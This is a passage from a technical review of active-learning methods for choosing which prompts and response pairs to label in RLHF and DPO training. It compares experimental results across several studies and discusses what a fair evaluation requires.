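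| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Choosing by reward gap alone raised the win rate by one to six percentage points over random choice. Entropy is the only part of the rule that uses sample disagreement to choose prompts, and on its own it stayed within about two points of random. Adding entropy to the reward gap helped on reviews but not consistently on summaries, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend leaving it out. A measure based on meaning instead of wording might have done better. GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the gains show only a closer match to GPT-4's preferences.

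### Avoiding near-duplicates

Gleave and Irving's reward ensemble did not beat random choice on human labels. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, trace part of the problem to choosing prompts in batches. Suppose the pool contains forty versions of the question about red wine on cotton, and the ensemble is unsure about all of them. A rule that ranks by uncertainty may put all forty in the same batch, because the scores don't change until the labels come back, even though labeling a few would probably have settled the rest.

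Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen:

score = U(x, y₁, y₂) + w · [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d]

U is the ensemble's mutual information about which response wins. D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its k-th nearest neighbour, so it is large where prompts are sparse. The number n(x) counts the chosen prompts closer to x than that neighbour, d is the number of dimensions in which the language model represents a prompt, and w sets the weight of the bonus. The digamma function ψ makes each additional chosen neighbour count for less, so the first lowers the bracket by 1/d, the second by 1/(2d) and the third by 1/(3d). The method updates these counts after every pick, so picking one wine-stain question makes another less likely to be picked in the same batch.

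The ensemble consists of small networks on top of one frozen language model, which needs to process each response only once. Melo and colleagues tested it on 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Ranking prompts by uncertainty alone was again no better than choosing them at random, and only about 70% of the prompts it selected for each batch were distinct. With BAL-PM, nearly all the prompts were distinct, and the reward model needed 33% fewer labels than with random selection to predict human choices equally well. On news articles, which the training data did not include, it needed 68% fewer. The reduction on Reddit posts was about the same with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters as with the 7-billion-parameter one.

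This is the best evidence that choosing prompts can save human work, because people supplied the labels. However, Melo and colleagues tested the reward model on held-out labels and did not train a policy with it. The pool was also unusually repetitive, with more than six comparisons for each of its roughly 14,000 distinct posts, so a project whose prompts are all different would probably save less. The diversity bonus can also wrongly favor nonsense prompts, which may look novel because they lie far from everything else.

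### Ranking by how much training could change the policy

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, rank prompts by how much DPO could learn from them. They sample five responses, score each with an existing reward model, and turn every pair of scores into a Bradley–Terry probability p. The preference variance is then

PVar = average of (p − ½)², over all ordered pairs of responses

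The mean of p is always ½ because each pair appears in both orders. If the reward model scores all five responses equally, the variance is 0. If one response scores 3 points above four equal ones, p is 95% in one order and 5% in the other for four of the ten pairs, and the variance is 0.08, out of a maximum of 0.25. In the paper's illustration, "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance, while "How to hack a computer?" has a high one because the responses range from refusals to instructions.

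Guo and colleagues proved that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most C times the cube root of its preference variance, where C depends on the model and the length of the responses. A prompt with zero variance therefore has zero gradient and doesn't change the policy. For other prompts the bound is loose, because even a variance of 0.001 has a cube root of 0.1, about a sixth of its largest possible value. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a high variance doesn't guarantee a useful label.

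To test the ranking, they trained Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral (7B) on half the prompts from each of two datasets. Training on the half with the highest variance beat training on a random half in all four cases, by 0.2 to 3.4 points on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score. Xie and colleagues report that changing the random seed can shift scores by three or four points, so it could account for gains of this size, although it helps that all four are positive. In another experiment, training on the top tenth of prompts scored 34.3% and training on all of them scored 32.5%. That experiment did not include a random tenth, so the gain may come partly from training on less data.

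Preference variance is highest when the reward model scores some responses much higher than others, so it doesn't measure uncertainty about what people want. The reward model could often label these prompts itself. Preference variance also misses prompts where every response makes the same mistake, because identical wrong answers get equal rewards.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, also rank by the effect on the policy, but they keep track of what earlier labels have covered. For each pair they calculate the gradient of each response's implicit reward, which shows how the policy's parameters would have to move to raise it. Writing z for the difference between the two gradients, the rule picks the pair with the largest

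√(zᵀ V⁻¹ z)

where V adds up zzᵀ over the pairs already chosen. This has the same form as the uncertainty that Xiong and colleagues used to train a second policy, with gradients in place of known features. A pair scores low if earlier pairs moved the parameters in similar directions. Because a language model has billions of parameters, Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added weights and compress each one to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same length, since their size otherwise depends on how long the response is.

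This kind of choice is called D-optimal design, which plans measurements to maximize the determinant of the information matrix. Adding one pair raises the logarithm of V's determinant by log(1 + zᵀV⁻¹z), so the rule makes the largest possible increase at each step. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that recent papers adapt this design to preference labels in several ways. Liu and colleagues show that the full information matrix also weights each pair by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response wins. That weight is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and about 0.01 when one has a 99% chance. ActiveDPO omits the weight, so it can use labels on pairs whose outcome is already nearly certain.

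In each round, Lin and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts, generated three responses to each and obtained 50 labels from a reward model. On two tasks and three models with two to seven billion parameters, their rule led to higher average rewards than random choice. Those averages came from the same reward model's scores on only 100 prompts. They note that results tend to differ less between rules on larger models.

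Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well on Gemma (2B) in these tests. On Llama 2 (7B), it started well but then fell below random choice. Lin and colleagues suggest that once the implicit reward becomes accurate, the pairs with the largest gaps are mostly ones the policy already ranks correctly, which is the case where p(1 − p) is small.

They also found that the most useful labels depend on the model. After they fine-tuned Gemma on two different sets of examples, the preference dataset that gave one version its best win rate gave the other its worst. In earlier work by Diao and colleagues on choosing worked examples, however, questions chosen by Llama 2 helped GPT-3.5 slightly more on school mathematics than the questions GPT-3.5 chose itself. Questions that are difficult for one model may be difficult for many, but prompts for preference training probably have to be ranked again when the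 policy changes.

### A case where random choice must fail

Choosing prompts at random can easily miss a rare kind of prompt. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a constructed example in which this leaves the policy with an error that does not shrink.

Every prompt in the example has two responses, A and B, and A's reward is always higher by 9.2. The reward is a weighted sum of two features. On ordinary prompts, A beats B on the first feature and ties on the second. On a single odd prompt, A is worse on the first feature but much better on the second. If 500 of 10,000 prompts are labeled at random, the odd prompt is left out about 95% of the time. Because A's lead is so large, people almost always choose A, and the fitted reward model attributes A's advantage entirely to the first feature. The model then scores B higher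 on the odd prompt, and choosing B there loses the full 9.2 in reward. The proof shows that the chance of this is 90% or more.

Das and colleagues' own rule, Active Preference Optimization (APO), would avoid this mistake. It calculates uncertainty much as ActiveDPO does, but from a fixed set of features instead of gradients. After one ordinary prompt has been labelled, the odd prompt has the highest uncertainty, so APO selects it next. Das and colleagues proved that APO's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels.

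The result depends heavily on measuring failure by the shortfall on the worst prompt, as Das and colleagues do. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the shortfall in the example is less than 0.001, too small to show up in an ordinary win rate. The shortfall on the rare prompt would still matter if that prompt concerned a drug overdose, but the theorem gives a project that cares about typical quality no reason to avoid choosing at random. The example also requires far fewer labels than prompts, a linear reward with known features, and a rare prompt whose features point against the usual pattern. If the rare prompt resembled the ordinary ones, their labels would carry over to it.

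The guarantee for APO is also weaker than it looks. It contains the factor √(κd/T), where d is the number of features and κ grows as comparisons become more one-sided. In the example above, κ is at least 10,000, so this factor alone is about 6. The remaining terms push the bound into the thousands, ignoring an unspecified constant, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the example where random choice fails.

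On film reviews written by GPT-2, a reward model trained on the 5% of available labels that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On dialogues with Gemma (2B), the policy trained with APO beat the one trained on randomly chosen labels 60% of the time. Das and colleagues had raised the share of near-ties in that training pool to 56%, from about 43% in the original collection, and they expected this to hurt random choice. Lin and colleagues found APO's results inconsistent across models, although they ran it without refreshing the responses.

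### A direct comparison on newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether actively choosing what to label still helps when the policy is a recent model that writes fresh responses throughout training. It used the combination of entropy and reward gap from Muldrew and colleagues. The policies were Llama 3.2 (3B), Qwen3 (1.7B), Gemma (2B) and Qwen2.5 (7B), and the prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from automated judges of very different quality, from DeBERTa, a small and fairly old reward model, through the stronger Skywork and the safety model Beaver, to three versions of GPT-5.

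For each combination, they made three training runs per rule. They recorded the win rate against the policy's starting point and the change in accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. The table shows a few of them, with the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Prompts, judge and policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
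|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3 | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama 3.2 | 93% | 72% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5 | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Skywork, Gemma | 53% | 56% | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Preference training on the actively chosen labels did not improve Qwen2.5 when GPT-5 was the judge. Oh and colleagues think a recent model's own responses are already informative enough that a random sample of them can teach it most of what it can learn.

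The active rule's one advantage was that fewer runs collapsed. In one run with Gemma and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, yet the win rate had passed 70%, presumably because an empty response is harmless.

Average accuracy fell by more than five points in seven of the 27 combinations under random choice and in three under the active rule. The difference is clearest for Gemma on harmlessness prompts, but it is based on very few runs. The figures for Gemma with Beaver are consistent with one bad run out of three, in which accuracy fell by roughly 28 points. On general instructions with Skywork as the judge, Gemma's accuracy collapsed under both rules. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama 3.2's accuracy collapsed only under the active rule.

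The active rule was also slow, taking 181 seconds for each cycle of choosing, labelling and training, compared with 9 for random choice. This seems to be a weak argument against using it with human labels, though Oh and colleagues treat it as a strong one. Their settings imply about 64 labels per cycle, so the rule added less than three seconds of computing per label, while Gleave and Irving allowed people five minutes for each comparison. Needing even 1% fewer labels would roughly make up for the extra computing time. That time matters much more when a model supplies each label in a second or two.

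Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and its weakest part, the policy's entropy, had added little in the original experiments. BAL-PM's diversity bonus and rules based on a reward ensemble could do better. No policy had more than seven billion parameters, automated judges supplied every label, and in the GPT-5 runs the judge that labelled the pairs also scored the policies. Muldrew and colleagues saw their gains with 256 to 768 labels, whereas these runs lasted 625 steps of 64 pairs each, so an early advantage could have disappeared by the end of training.

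Even so, neither study gives a project much reason to choose high-entropy prompts, where a policy's responses vary most, over a random sample. Removing near-duplicates has better support, because BAL-PM reduced the number of labels needed in experiments with real human labels. A project that can make only one change to random selection should probably remove near-duplicates.

### What a fair test needs

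These results conflict partly because of how the researchers scored the policies. In most of the experiments, they used the same model to supply the labels and to judge which policy was better.

| Study | Source of the labels | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Melo and colleagues | People | Held-out human labels, for a reward model |
| Guo and colleagues, half the prompts | A reward model | A separate automated judge |
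| Lin and colleagues | A reward model | The same reward model |
| Das and colleagues, film reviews | A sentiment classifier | The same classifier |
| Oh and colleagues, GPT-5 runs | A GPT-5 model | The same GPT-5 model |

A rule can look good under this arrangement because it finds the labeller's quirks faster. A fair test would use a separate judge, and people should compare at least a sample of the final responses. With 500 human comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points, so a sample of that size can confirm a large gain but not a small one.

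Both arms of the test need the same number of labels, pool of prompts, way of generating responses and amount of training. The pool should resemble the prompts the project will face, without extra near-ties that would make random choice look worse. Comparing the arms at several label budgets also helps. On film reviews, choosing prompts by reward gap beat random choice by six points at 256 labels and by two at 768, so a test at only one of those budgets would mislead anyone planning for the other.

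A random draw from a pool without near-duplicates would make a useful third arm. If a complicated rule beats plain random choice but not this simpler method, the project can skip the ensemble and the gradients. Rules for choosing pairs also need a random baseline, since some of them lose to it. Any scheme that has a machine label the skipped prompts needs one too.

Three runs per selection rule are too few to reliably detect the gains at stake. In Muldrew and colleagues' summarization experiments, win rates varied by about three points from one run to the next. With that much variation, each rule needs about 16 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of three points. With three runs, the gain would have to be around seven points for the same chance of detection. Sixteen runs are practical for a small model with simulated labels, but hardly with human ones, so a project may have to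 choose the rule in simulation and check it once with human labels.

The scores should include general ability and simple counts, such as the number of empty responses, because the silent Gemma policy would have looked like a success on win rate alone. The total effort should include the rejected responses, the scoring and any retraining of an ensemble, as well as people's time. Rare but serious kinds of prompt need their own score. If they make up 1% of the test, a policy that went from losing all of them to winning all of them would raise its overall win rate by only one percentage point.

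## Choosing which two responses people compare

A project usually pays for a label on only one pair of responses to each prompt, and choosing that pair at random often wastes the label. In the wine-stain example, 11 of the 28 pairs compare two versions of the same remedy. A label on a random pair therefore has a 39% chance of showing only which wording someone preferred, even if the project chose the prompt well.

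Asghari and colleagues sampled sixteen answers to a question about whether a comment on water intake was positive or negative. One possible pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and another was "positive" and "Neutral." Only the second pair requires the labeller to judge the comment's sentiment.

Pairs with different content can waste labels too. If one response is plainly worse, anyone can predict the result. If both are poor, knowing which is less poor does little to improve the policy.

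### Four responses and three reward models

Several rules for choosing pairs use a reward ensemble, and a small invented example shows how differently they behave. Three reward models score four responses to the wine-stain question:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cold water and detergent, with a reason | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| B: cold water and detergent, no reason | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
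| C: salt | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| D: hydrogen peroxide | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The first rule, which goes back to the robot and Atari experiments of 2017, picks the pair with the largest variance in the predicted preference:

Var_k [σ(r_k(a) − r_k(b))]

Here r_k(a) is the score that model k gives response a. Model 1 gives salt a 27% chance of beating peroxide and the other two models give it 98%, so C and D have the largest variance, 0.113. A and C come next with 0.081. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, call this rule infomax and point out that it may be weak because it selects pairs for information about rewards, whether or not that information helps to find the best response. C and D, the pair with the largest variance, have the two lowest averages in the table.

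Double Thompson sampling picks two responses that could each be the best. It draws one reward model at random and takes the response that model ranks first. It then keeps drawing models until one ranks a different response first. Models 1 and 2 rank A first and model 3 ranks C first, so the rule compares A with C. It never picks D, because no model ranks D first.

A near-tie rule picks the pair with the smallest difference in average score. Here that is A and B, but all three models agree that these two are nearly equal, so a label would mostly record a taste for explanations. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* proposes a more careful version called remaining uncertainty:

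width of the confidence interval around the gap − |estimated gap|

Width here means the distance from the centre of the interval to its edge. If we approximate it by one standard deviation across the three models, B and C score highest, with 1.43 − 0.67 = 0.77. Two standard deviations would make the rule pick C and D instead, so the choice of width matters a lot.

A rule that favours moderate differences weights the uncertainty about the gap by how unpredictable the label is:

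p(1 − p) × Var_k [r_k(a) − r_k(b)]

where p is the preference probability at the average scores. This is a simplified form of D-optimal design, with the spread of the ensemble in place of the uncertainty that the design calculates from features. A and C win with 0.52, although B and C (0.46) and C and D (0.45) are close behind.

The last two rules look for large differences in quality. Both come from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They give each response a range of plausible rewards, from its average minus β standard deviations to its average plus β standard deviations. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest

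σ(top of a's range − bottom of b's range)

When β is 1, the top of A's range is 4.3 and the bottom of D's is −1.4, so it picks A and D. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each response from its range and keeps the response with the highest reward, then draws again and keeps the one with the lowest. It usually picks A and D too.

| Rule | Pair chosen |
|---|---|
| Largest variance (infomax) | C and D |
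| Double Thompson sampling | A and C |
| Smallest average gap | A and B |
| Remaining uncertainty | B and C |
| Moderate difference | A and C |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | A and D |

Between them the six rules choose five of the six possible pairs.

### Near ties or moderate differences

The argument for labeling near ties assumes that the goal is to predict the winner of every pair. If the confidence interval around a pair's reward gap lies entirely above zero, the winner is settled, and narrowing the interval doesn't change the prediction. A pair with a narrower interval that includes zero still needs more labels, but a rule that selects pairs only by interval width would choose the first pair instead.

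*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* proves that the difference in the number of labels needed can be large. Its example has d pairs, each depending on a separate feature, so a label on one pair reveals nothing about the others. The reward gap is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval needs on the order of d/ε² labels to settle every winner, because it keeps returning to pairs that are already settled. The remaining-uncertainty rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε at 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the second needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

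Most of the labels still go to the hardest pair, and it isn't obvious that finding the better response there is worth the effort. People choose the better response 52.5% of the time when the two rewards differ by 0.1, and 50.25% of the time when they differ by 0.01. At the smaller difference, identifying the better response takes on the order of 10,000 labels, although a policy that gives the worse one loses only 0.01 in reward. The proof assumes that no pair is exactly tied, since no number of labels would settle a tie.

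The paper's defence is that a reward model has to rank all the responses, not just find the best one. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues nearly the opposite, that labels should help find a good policy and that learning the reward equally well everywhere may not do that.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, make the case for moderate differences. They apply D-optimal design to the full information matrix, including the weight p(1 − p) that ActiveDPO omits:

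I = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

where z is the difference between the two responses' features. A pair contributes little if the responses have nearly the same features, because z is then close to zero, and little if the winner is obvious, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

The trade-off is easy to calculate when there is one feature with a weight of 1. A pair with a reward gap of g then contributes g²p(1 − p) of information, where p is the probability that the better response wins. This is 0 for an exact tie, 0.20 at a gap of 1, 0.44 at 2.4 and 0.17 at 5. It peaks at a gap of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, so the most informative comparison in this case is a fairly clear one. With many features, a near tie can also be informative if the responses differ in several ways that cancel out in the total reward.

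Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods on questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, using responses from Gemma (2B and 7B) and Llama 3 (8B). An existing reward model supplied the labels. Each new reward model was a small network on top of fixed representations of the text. They scored it by how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was. Over five runs, D-optimal design and a variant that also counts earlier labels did best and varied least. These two beat random choice, choosing pairs with p nearest to one half, and choosing the largest predicted gap, among others. Both also did better when the labels came in small batches with retraining between batches.

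The same paper, published later as *Active Reward Modeling*, found that comparing responses to different prompts usually made each label more useful. The benefit was largest for pairs with p nearest to one half. A simulated labeller can easily compare a stain remedy with a poem about rain, but people may find the comparison meaningless, so this result seems the least likely to hold for human labellers.

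Results from training a policy directly on preferences give some support to choosing near ties. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 3 (8B) with DPO on 10,000 labelled pairs. They then sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts and calculated the policy's implicit reward for each response. Training on the pair with the smallest reward gap worked better than training on a random pair, which worked better than training on the pair with the largest gap. The order was the same whether GPT-4 or the reward model that had supplied the labels judged the trained policies.

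In a second test, Yang and colleagues took one random pair per prompt and ranked all the pairs by gap. Training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest gaps gave a clearly better policy than training on all 20,000, so adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps did harm. This conflicts with the gains that Muldrew and colleagues found from choosing pairs with large implicit-reward gaps early in training. Yang and colleagues began with a policy that had already learned from 10,000 labels, so it probably already ranked many of the large-gap pairs correctly, as Lin and colleagues suggested for Llama 2. Yang's starting policy correctly ranked 63% of the pairs with the largest gap for each prompt and 55% of those with the smallest.

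### Reward models that keep track of their own uncertainty

Rules based on an ensemble work only if its members disagree where labels are missing, but members trained on the same labels tend to converge on the same answers everywhere. An epistemic neural network is designed to prevent this. It takes an extra input, the epistemic index, and each value of the index gives a different reward for the same response. If the reward changes a lot with the index, the reward estimate is uncertain. In the simplest form, the index selects one member of an ensemble.

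Dwaracherla and colleagues placed ten small networks on top of a frozen copy of Gemini Nano, Google's smallest Gemini model at the time. Training penalised each network for moving away from its own random starting weights. Labels can outweigh this penalty where they exist, but elsewhere the networks stay near their different starting weights and so continue to disagree.

For each prompt, they sampled 100 responses from Gemini Nano and chose two for a simulated labeller, built on the larger Gemini Pro, to compare. They kept the policy fixed throughout. To test a reward model, they used it to pick the best of 100 responses and had the same labeller compare that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

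Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 labels to match the results from 30,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs. A third method, which favoured responses with high predicted rewards but did not estimate uncertainty, also did much worse than double Thompson sampling.

One test prompt shows how the uncertainty estimates helped. The simulated labeller preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but both methods wrongly favoured the second at some point during training. The ensemble's confidence interval still allowed for the first response to be better, and its prediction later recovered, while the prediction from the method without uncertainty estimates stayed wrong.

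### Ten times fewer labels

Asghari and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes several of the same researchers, applied the idea to a policy that changes during training. Their March 2026 experiments on Gemma (9B), described earlier, used 200,000 different training prompts. The current policy wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, which make 120 pairs, and the system sent the labeller the pair with the largest variance across 100 ensemble members.

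Each ensemble member combines a fixed random network with a trainable one. The trainable network can learn to cancel the random one where there are labels, but elsewhere the random networks make the members disagree. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the model's parameters.

The tenfold saving over offline training, from 200,000 labels to fewer than 20,000, combines two changes, and the experiment included an intermediate version that helps to separate them:

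| Version | Source of the responses | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random |
| Online | Current policy, updated every 64 labels | Random, two of sixteen |
| Online with pair choice | Current policy, updated every 64 labels | Largest variance, two of sixteen |

The difference between the first and second rows measures the benefit of fresh responses and continual updates, which was large on its own. The difference between the second and third rows measures the benefit of choosing the pair, which was a clear further improvement. The third version also had a slightly bigger network on top of the reward model, but Asghari and colleagues found that a similar change didn't help the other versions. The tenfold figure covers both steps, so a project that already trains online should expect a smaller saving from choosing pairs.

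The simulated labeller was a reward model that Google had trained on real human choices. Its answers were sampled from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so close calls were noisy, but the simulation left out human errors caused by fatigue or misreading. The same model also judged the final policies, a problem shared by most of the comparisons of prompt rules.

The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving at one million labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

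win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. They then read off that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training. A billion is 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 in the offline comparison. For the saving to grow from 10-fold to 1,000-fold over that range, b has to be roughly twice as large for their method as for offline training, and both curves have to keep their shape. Nothing in the experiment tests this.

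The system went through the prompts in random order and collected one label for each, and the researchers leave prompt selection to future work. Because they didn't test prompt selection, their results don't conflict with Oh and colleagues' finding that a rule based partly on high-entropy prompts mostly failed to beat random choice.

The team's choice of the variance rule is a little surprising, since double Thompson sampling had beaten it in 2024. This may be because the policy now improves during training, so most of its sixteen responses are reasonable and the rule wastes fewer labels on poor ones.

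### Thirty models and a different ranking

ActiveUltraFeedback tests several of the same rules in a different setting, and the variance-type rule ranks close to last. For each prompt, Melikidze and colleagues collected one response from each of 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated the rewards, a rule selected two of the 30 responses, and a large Qwen model simulated the labeller. Each rule produced a dataset of about 60,000 pairs. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model each time, they then trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model on each dataset.

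The policy gain below is the average improvement on four tests, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference. The starting model averaged 0.506 on these tests. The reward-model gain is the improvement on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models recognise the better response. The last two columns give the labeller's average score, out of 5, for the preferred and rejected responses.

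| Rule | Policy gain | Reward-model gain | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax (uncertainty only) | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| Always Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

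The last two columns explain much of the policy gain. InfoMax mostly chose small models whose quality is hard to predict, so even the preferred responses were mediocre. Double Thompson sampling chose two excellent responses of similar quality. DRTS and DeltaUCB paired an excellent response with a bad one, and 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs gave a better policy than 60,000 random pairs.

The ranking for reward models is different. InfoMax moves from well below random pairs to 0.019 above them, just under the 0.02 difference that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. On three other collections of prompts, it beat random pairs twice and lost once. DRTS and DeltaUCB score highest in the table, but over five repeated runs their average reward-model gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single result for random pairs. Their average policy gains in those runs were 0.114 and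 0.101, still more than twice the result for random pairs. Choosing pairs with large gaps therefore clearly helped the policy, but its benefit for the reward model is doubtful.

InfoMax also differs from the variance rule that Asghari and colleagues used. It picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities, but it computes that range from a separate range for each response, so it ignores whether the reward models agree about the difference between the two. In the wine-stain example with β at 1, InfoMax would pick A and B, the two versions of the same advice, because each has an uncertain score. The variance rule would rank that pair second to last, because all three models give A and B similar scores. (With β at 2, the value used for training the policy, InfoMax would pick A and C.) InfoMax's poor result is therefore only partial evidence against the variance rule.

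The gains from large gaps also depend on the test and the loss function. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random pairs came from the general preference test, AlpacaEval 2, where scores move much more than on the other tests. Melikidze and colleagues also tried IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO with different loss functions. DRTS's lead over random pairs fell from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The lead with SimPO is no larger than the variation between SimPO runs with different random seeds.

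DRTS needs bad responses to pair with the good ones. When Melikidze and colleagues removed the 15 smaller models from the pool, the policy gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models gave a gain of 0.090, so ten models are enough if they include weak ones. A project that samples only from its own policy may not have such large quality gaps between responses to choose from.

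The method also relied on earlier labels, because the ensemble was built on top of Skywork, a reward model already trained on preference data. This presumably made large gaps much easier to predict from the start. A project in a new subject area, with no such reward model, would first have to train one to recognise good and bad responses.

### What the reward model needs and what the policy needs

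The two studies' findings can both be right because a label that is very useful for training a reward model can be poor data for training a policy directly. Asghari and colleagues use labels to train the reward model, which then scores responses for the policy. Melikidze and colleagues, in their DPO experiments, train the policy on the labelled pairs themselves.

A short calculation makes this concrete. At the start of DPO training, the policy is the same as the reference policy, so every labelled pair has a weight of ½. If A wins, training pushes the policy towards A and away from B with that weight, and if B wins, it pushes equally hard the other way. When A has a probability p of winning, the average push towards A is

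½p − ½(1 − p) = p − ½

For the reward model, the factor that measures how unpredictable the label is remains p(1 − p).

| Chance that A wins | Average push on the policy, p − ½ | Unpredictability of the label, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The clear pair pushes the policy nine times as hard on average, while the close pair's label is about five times as unpredictable. The calculation omits how much the responses' features differ, which also affects both quantities, but it shows why one ranking of pairs can't serve both purposes.

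Asghari and colleagues use both kinds of pair. The labeller sees the pair with the most uncertain outcome. The policy then trains on that pair and on the responses that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest among the sixteen. It also trains on high–low pairs from a fresh batch of unlabelled prompts. The policy in this study therefore also learns from large gaps, but the reward model finds them and people would not need to label them.

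This also helps explain the results for near ties in DPO. Yang and colleagues measured the gap between the two responses with the policy's own implicit reward, so a large gap often meant that the policy already preferred one response and had less to learn from the pair. Melikidze and colleagues measured it with a separate reward model, before the policy had any preference training. Pairs with a large gap in quality but a small gap in implicit reward are probably the most useful for DPO.

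Double Thompson sampling gave the best reward models in the 2024 experiments but worse ones than random choice in ActiveUltraFeedback. The difference may come from the tests. The earlier test measured how well the reward model could find the best of 100 responses from a single policy, while RewardBench 2 draws on a much wider range of material. A reward model trained mostly on comparisons between excellent responses may do well on the first test and poorly on the second, though no experiment here tests that explanation.

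None of these experiments collected new labels from people, either. The Qwen labeller in ActiveUltraFeedback agreed with human judgements on only 63% of comparisons in one check. Human labels would probably hurt the near-tie rules most, because people are least consistent when two responses seem about equally good, as in the small repeat test described earlier.

When training a reward model, the evidence favours asking people about pairs on which the ensemble disagrees, preferably where both responses have some chance of being the best. Pairs with a large gap in quality are better for training the policy directly with DPO, but they may not need a person to label them. For the Qwen pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues used no labels and assumed that the 32-billion-parameter model's response was better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. The resulting policy had the largest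 gain in the table.

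## Labelling the remaining prompts by machine

A project that asks people to label only the disputed prompts can have a model pick the better response to each of the others, then train the policy on both sets of labels. Researchers call this routing. It gets some use out of every prompt, but it increases the danger from mistakes that every response to a prompt repeats. Skipping such a prompt only misses a chance to correct the policy, whereas a model's label may favour the mistake, and training then makes the mistake more common.

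### How AERO divides the labels

AERO, the method of Singhal and colleagues, routes prompts by the vote entropy of a reward ensemble, which consists of 20 small output heads on one pretrained encoder. Each round has six steps:

1. Draw 128 prompts and sample 20 responses to each from the current policy.
2. Let each head vote for its favourite response, and compute the vote entropy for each prompt.
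3. Find a threshold that splits the 128 scores into a high group and a low group.
4. Buy a label for one pair of responses to each prompt in the high group.
5. Let the ensemble choose and label one pair for each prompt in the low group.
6. Train the ensemble on the bought labels only, and train the policy on all the labels with DPO.

The threshold comes from Otsu's method, which originally separated the dark and light parts of an image. For every possible split of the scores, it computes

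w₀ w₁ (u₀ − u₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the fractions of prompts in the two groups and u₀ and u₁ are the groups' average scores. The split with the largest value wins. If six prompts score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, splitting them in the middle gives 0.16, and moving one prompt to either side gives 0.10. The threshold adapts to each batch, and the share of prompts above it ranged from 19% to 66%. It has no fixed meaning, though. In a batch where the heads agree about nearly everything, some prompts still go to the labeller, and in a batch where they disagree about nearly everything, the ensemble still labels some.

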